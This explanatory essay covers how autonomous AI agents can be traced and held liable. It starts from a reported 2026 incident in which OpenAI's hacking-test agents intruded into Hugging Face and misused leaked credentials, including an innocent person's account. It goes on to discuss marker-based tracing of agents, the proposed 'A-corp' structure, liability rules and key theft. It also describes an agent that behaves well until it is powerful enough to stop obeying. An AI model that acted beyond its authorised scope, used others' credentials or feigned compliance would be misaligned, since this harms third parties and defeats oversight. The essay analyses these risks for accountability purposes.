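On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and knew which credentials were affected. But according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know which AI model the agent used, or whether a model provider hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

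The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. At first, OpenAI didn't know what they had done either. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

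On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but the alert did not indicate that Hugging Face was involved. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account on another service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the two companies had been investigating the same agents.

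Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. It is unclear from the public accounts when Hugging Face noticed the name, which would have been weak evidence on its own because the intruder could have been attacking OpenAI too. The link became convincing only when the two companies compared their evidence, which they did because OpenAI discovered its own problem and contacted Hugging Face.

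### Tracing an agent through the model provider's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to illustrate a general problem. The victim can see what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The model provider's logs tie every model call to an account, but the provider can't tell which session caused the harm. The paper proposes using a recognisable marker to link what the victim sees to the provider's logs.

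Suppose an agent is sending scam messages to customers of Ana's bank:

1. The bank reports the messages to an authority, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority replies to the agent with a message that contains a made-up reference code. The agent's software passes the message to its AI model, so the code ends up in the model provider's log.
3. The authority notes the time and asks each participating provider to search for the code in sessions around then.
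4. The provider that finds the code looks up the account. It can warn the account holder or suspend the account, and the police can ask for the holder's name through the usual legal process.

This works without a register, and agents don't have to identify themselves to everyone they meet.

In the researchers' tests, a simple text search found every reference code they had put into a conversation. A code can still get lost on the way to the model, for example if the agent's software first summarises a web page or transcribes a phone call. The authority can instead use a combination of ordinary features, such as the caller's mood, the topic and a habit of speech. Angry callers are common, but few conversations at any one moment share the same five features. The provider uses a classifier to count how many of the chosen features each session contains, and reports a match if there are enough.

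Chocron and colleagues tested this on conversations written by an AI model, pages from a public web archive, and an agent solving 15 website security puzzles. The last column of the table shows how many unrelated sessions would match if 10,000 were active at the time.

| Material | Features placed | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Wrong matches in 10,000 |
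|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations, stricter | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages, stricter | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Security puzzles | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

A unique reference code is strong evidence of which session was responsible, but a combination of features only produces a list of possible sessions. Even with the stricter rule for conversations, the search would return 20 innocent sessions and miss the right one about a fifth of the time. An investigator could repeat the test with new features and keep only the sessions that match both times.

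The real error rates may be higher. The marked web pages and puzzle sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The false match rate for the puzzles comes from only 150 sessions, and none of the tests used a real provider's logs.

The marker can be any long, unusual text that the agent has read, so Hugging Face could have sent model providers a line from its own files to search for. But this would have revealed the source only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

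The method doesn't cover agents whose models run on their operators' own hardware, because no provider has a log of them. This gap is serious because a criminal could run a freely downloadable model, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The method also depends on providers keeping logs and cooperating, possibly in several countries.

A search could identify innocent people even when the match is correct. If the authority put its marker on a public web page, the search would find every agent that read the page around that time, including one working for a journalist. A government could use the same method to find the readers of a banned website. Putting the marker in a direct reply to the suspect agent is much safer.

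Chocron and colleagues would let only authorized bodies make requests. The provider would limit the number of requests, log them for auditors and run each search itself, so that the requesting body never received unrelated conversations. Someone would review each match before acting on it. Requiring a court order to release the account holder's name would be a sensible addition, at least when the requesting body is part of the state.

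### Thin and thick identity

Successfully tracing an agent's action leads to an account, and usually from there to a person or company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this link to a human "thin" identity, and compare it to the rule that banks must know who their customers are. Their "thick" identity distinguishes one AI actor from another.

They explain the difference with a story set in 2030. Suppose Ana's agent offers to speed up her home internet, and she taps "yes". The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's AI model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs list a version of her agent that nobody recognises, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

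To establish thin identity, investigators have to find out which people or companies these agents were working for. To establish thick identity, they also have to decide how many AI actors there were. The original agent and its copies might count as one actor or as 18, and the other company's model might be grouped with them or counted separately.

Arbel and colleagues think the second question matters because people often can't foresee or prevent what their agents do. If a supermarket employee attacks a customer, the law punishes the employee, even if the customer can also sue the supermarket. They want the law to be able to penalise an AI actor in a similar way, by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its task.

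Such a penalty works only if it falls on the right actor. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, in a town that always punishes Anna. Betty has no reason to behave if she doesn't care about her sister. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, the town has to punish both.

Sharing a model doesn't make two agents a single actor. If one copy is told to book Ana a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen, they may compete for the same budget. Agents from different companies may also work closely together towards one goal.

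### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. People would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. If Ana had used one, it would have worked like this:

1. Ana sets up the A-corp. A public registry records the company, its owner and its public key.
2. The agent that manages the company receives the private key.
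3. That agent gives its copies tokens with narrower permissions. One copy may look at the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
4. Other companies check each signature and its limits against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owner.

The tokens resemble the delegated grants that railways or banks could accept from an agent. But Arbel and colleagues add a strict rule that anything an agent does with the A-corp's key or tokens counts as the company's own act. An A-corp couldn't argue that its agent had acted outside the job, as an ordinary company sometimes can about an employee, because the law wouldn't recognise the agent as a separate person.

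They compare the system's privacy to that of a card payment, in which the shop checks the card and only the bank knows the customer. But they also want ownership changes recorded publicly, so a legislature would have to decide who may search for owners' names.

Arbel and colleagues expect banks and shops to prefer dealing with registered A-corps, but they don't think that is enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. They therefore want the law to eventually require agents that take significant public actions to register, and require businesses to check them. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

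The registry takes care of thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives:

- An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both.
- If the company causes harm, a court can take its assets, which makes the goal harder to reach.
- The managing agent therefore has reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest.
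- Managers will sometimes choose badly. Their companies will waste their assets and fail, and the A-corps that survive will be those whose agents work towards the same ends.

The law would treat the whole company as one actor, and the company would have strong reasons to behave like one. Outsiders would not have to work out which agents share a goal.

No A-corp exists yet, so the evidence for this reasoning is indirect. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour when legal penalties change. This supports the claim that agents can respond to penalties, but it doesn't show that a company of agents would settle on common goals.

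A company with few assets also has little to lose. Let *g* be what an A-corp gains by breaking the law, *p* the chance that a court makes it pay, *L* the damages and *A* its assets. A court can't collect more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it only if

*p* × min(*L*, *A*) > *g*.

Suppose Ana's A-corp owns $5,000, the contractor's losses are $200,000, and the company has a 50% chance of having to pay. It can lose only the $5,000 it owns, so its expected penalty is 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500, and a shortcut worth $3,000 is still profitable.

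Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an A-corp owner's loss to the value of her stake, as with other companies. Courts could make her pay more if she had given the A-corp too little money or used it to hide fraud. Compulsory insurance would be a more predictable remedy, especially for victims who never chose to deal with the A-corp.

### Objections to A-corps

Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine can influence an agent whether or not it feels anything, provided the agent changes its plans when an option becomes more expensive. Their claim is only about behaviour, which makes it a good answer to the objection that software has no desires to frustrate and no fear of punishment. However, an agent that misjudges the risk of a fine may not change its plans at all.

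They also consider an agent that behaves well until it has enough power to stop obeying. An A-corp might help such an agent by giving it assets. They reply that the agent would otherwise gather resources out of sight, whereas courts can monitor and seize an A-corp's assets. Other A-corps would also have an interest in stopping it, because they benefit from a stable legal order. This reply is least convincing where it matters most, because an agent powerful enough to stop obeying may no longer need courts, banks or trading partners.

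They respond to the worry that A-corps could end up with much of the economy by arguing that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People could also still vote for limits on A-corps.

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a summary by Arbel and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registered ones are easier to control. The bill makes automated companies pay for harm, but they criticise it for having no registry of keys or owners, so a victim may not be able to find out which company to sue.

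Other scholars doubt that AI needs companies of its own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that software already makes trades and contracts for people without being a legal person. It adds that limited liability tempts owners of ordinary companies to take risks at other people's expense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that personhood means little without enforceable consequences, and nobody can jail an AI system. It cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who warned in 2018 that algorithms could use companies to operate beyond the reach of regulators. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could deny unregistered agents access to computing power and large markets.

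*The Static Agent Assumption* agrees with their account of the problem but not with their solution. It argues that an agent can change within a single task, so a penalty designed for a stable actor may not work. It also argues that failing companies would disappear too slowly to prevent harm, and that a requirement to use A-corps would be hard to undo later. It would still keep the registry, but enact it as a separate law. The registry seems the best part to try first, because it can link agents to people even if the theory about incentives is wrong.

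### Knowing who did it doesn't settle who pays

Suppose investigators have identified everyone in Ana's case. One company operates her agent, another provides its AI model, and an issuer has certified the operator. There is no A-corp. The defence contractor has spent $200,000 checking and repairing its network and wants the money back.

The contractor now knows whom it could sue, but each claim depends on facts that no identity check contains:

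| Party | What would strengthen the claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the user | She told the agent to use any network it could find | She agreed only to an improvement of her own connection |
| The operator | It let agents join other people's networks without asking | It had blocked this, and Ana removed the block |
| The model provider | It knew that the model often ignored such limits and warned nobody | It had warned the operator and supplied a safeguard |
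| The issuer | It certified the operator's safety controls without checking them | It certified only the operator's name |

How much these facts matter depends on the law. Under a negligence rule, the contractor has to show that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, a party may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the case depends more on identifying that party. Legislators still have to decide which party that should be. One advantage of making the operator pay first is that the operator chose the model, set the agent's permissions and can buy insurance. It could then try to recover part of the money from the model provider under their contract.

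The contractor can't sue the agent because it isn't a legal entity. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that the tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it. The case was fairly simple because the chatbot worked for the airline and spoke to the airline's own customer. In Ana's case, the contractor has no contract with anyone involved, and several companies had some control over what her agent did.

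In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the user, the operator and the model provider, so no other party shared the blame. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. The absence of malicious intent matters a great deal to a prosecutor, but it is a much weaker defence against a civil claim that OpenAI was careless.

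### When the evidence points to an innocent party

OpenAI's agents stored their files in an account belonging to someone who had nothing to do with the tests. Its credential had already leaked onto the internet, and the agents used the account from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face also found the account in its investigation, so an investigator who looked only at the login could have suspected the owner. In all, OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the incident.

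OpenAI's records showed who had really used the account. Without them, the owner could have shown that the credential had leaked, but not that somebody else had used it.

A cloned signing key causes the same problem. Suppose a thief copies the private key of the booking agent that Ana uses and orders €5,000 of gift cards from a shop. The signature is valid, and the shop wants the agent's operator to pay. Each kind of evidence answers only part of the question:

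| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The signature | Somebody with the key signed exactly this order | Whether the operator or a thief used the key |
| The operator's log | Whether the operator's agent recorded the order | Whether the operator deleted an entry |
| The model provider's log | Whether the operator's account made a matching model call | Whether the order came from another provider's model or a private one |
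| Hardware attestation | Whether the order came from the registered machine | Whether an intruder controlled that machine |
| The issuer's revocation record | Whether anyone had reported the theft before the order | When the theft took place |

The operator can make a copied key easier to detect by having its software number every request before signing it. If the shop has a signed request number 412 for gift cards and the railway has a different request number 412 for a train ticket, two programs are probably using the same key. The numbers don't show which program is genuine. A dishonest operator might also reuse a number deliberately to get out of a purchase it regretted.

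The operator could make its log more convincing by sending a hash of it to an independent company every hour, so that later deletions could be detected. If the log was intact and didn't contain the order, that would support the operator's account, but it wouldn't rule out a second agent that the operator had never logged.

The model provider's log can mislead too. If a thief runs a scam with a stolen API key, the search that Chocron and colleagues propose will find the correct account but lead the police to the victim of the theft. The provider should look for signs of a stolen key, such as requests from an unfamiliar network, before it reports the account holder as a suspect.

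Under Arbel and colleagues' strict rule, an A-corp would apparently have to pay for the gift cards even if a thief had copied its key. That gives every company a strong reason to guard its key and gives shops certainty, but it is harsh on a small owner whose security was reasonable. By contrast, American law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Lawmakers could set a similar limit for people who promptly report a stolen agent key, and make the shop bear more of the loss if it accepted an unusually large order without asking for confirmation.

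Such a rule can divide a loss even if no one establishes who stole the key. A criminal court needs evidence that the accused gave the order, and a valid signature from a key that others may have copied isn't enough.
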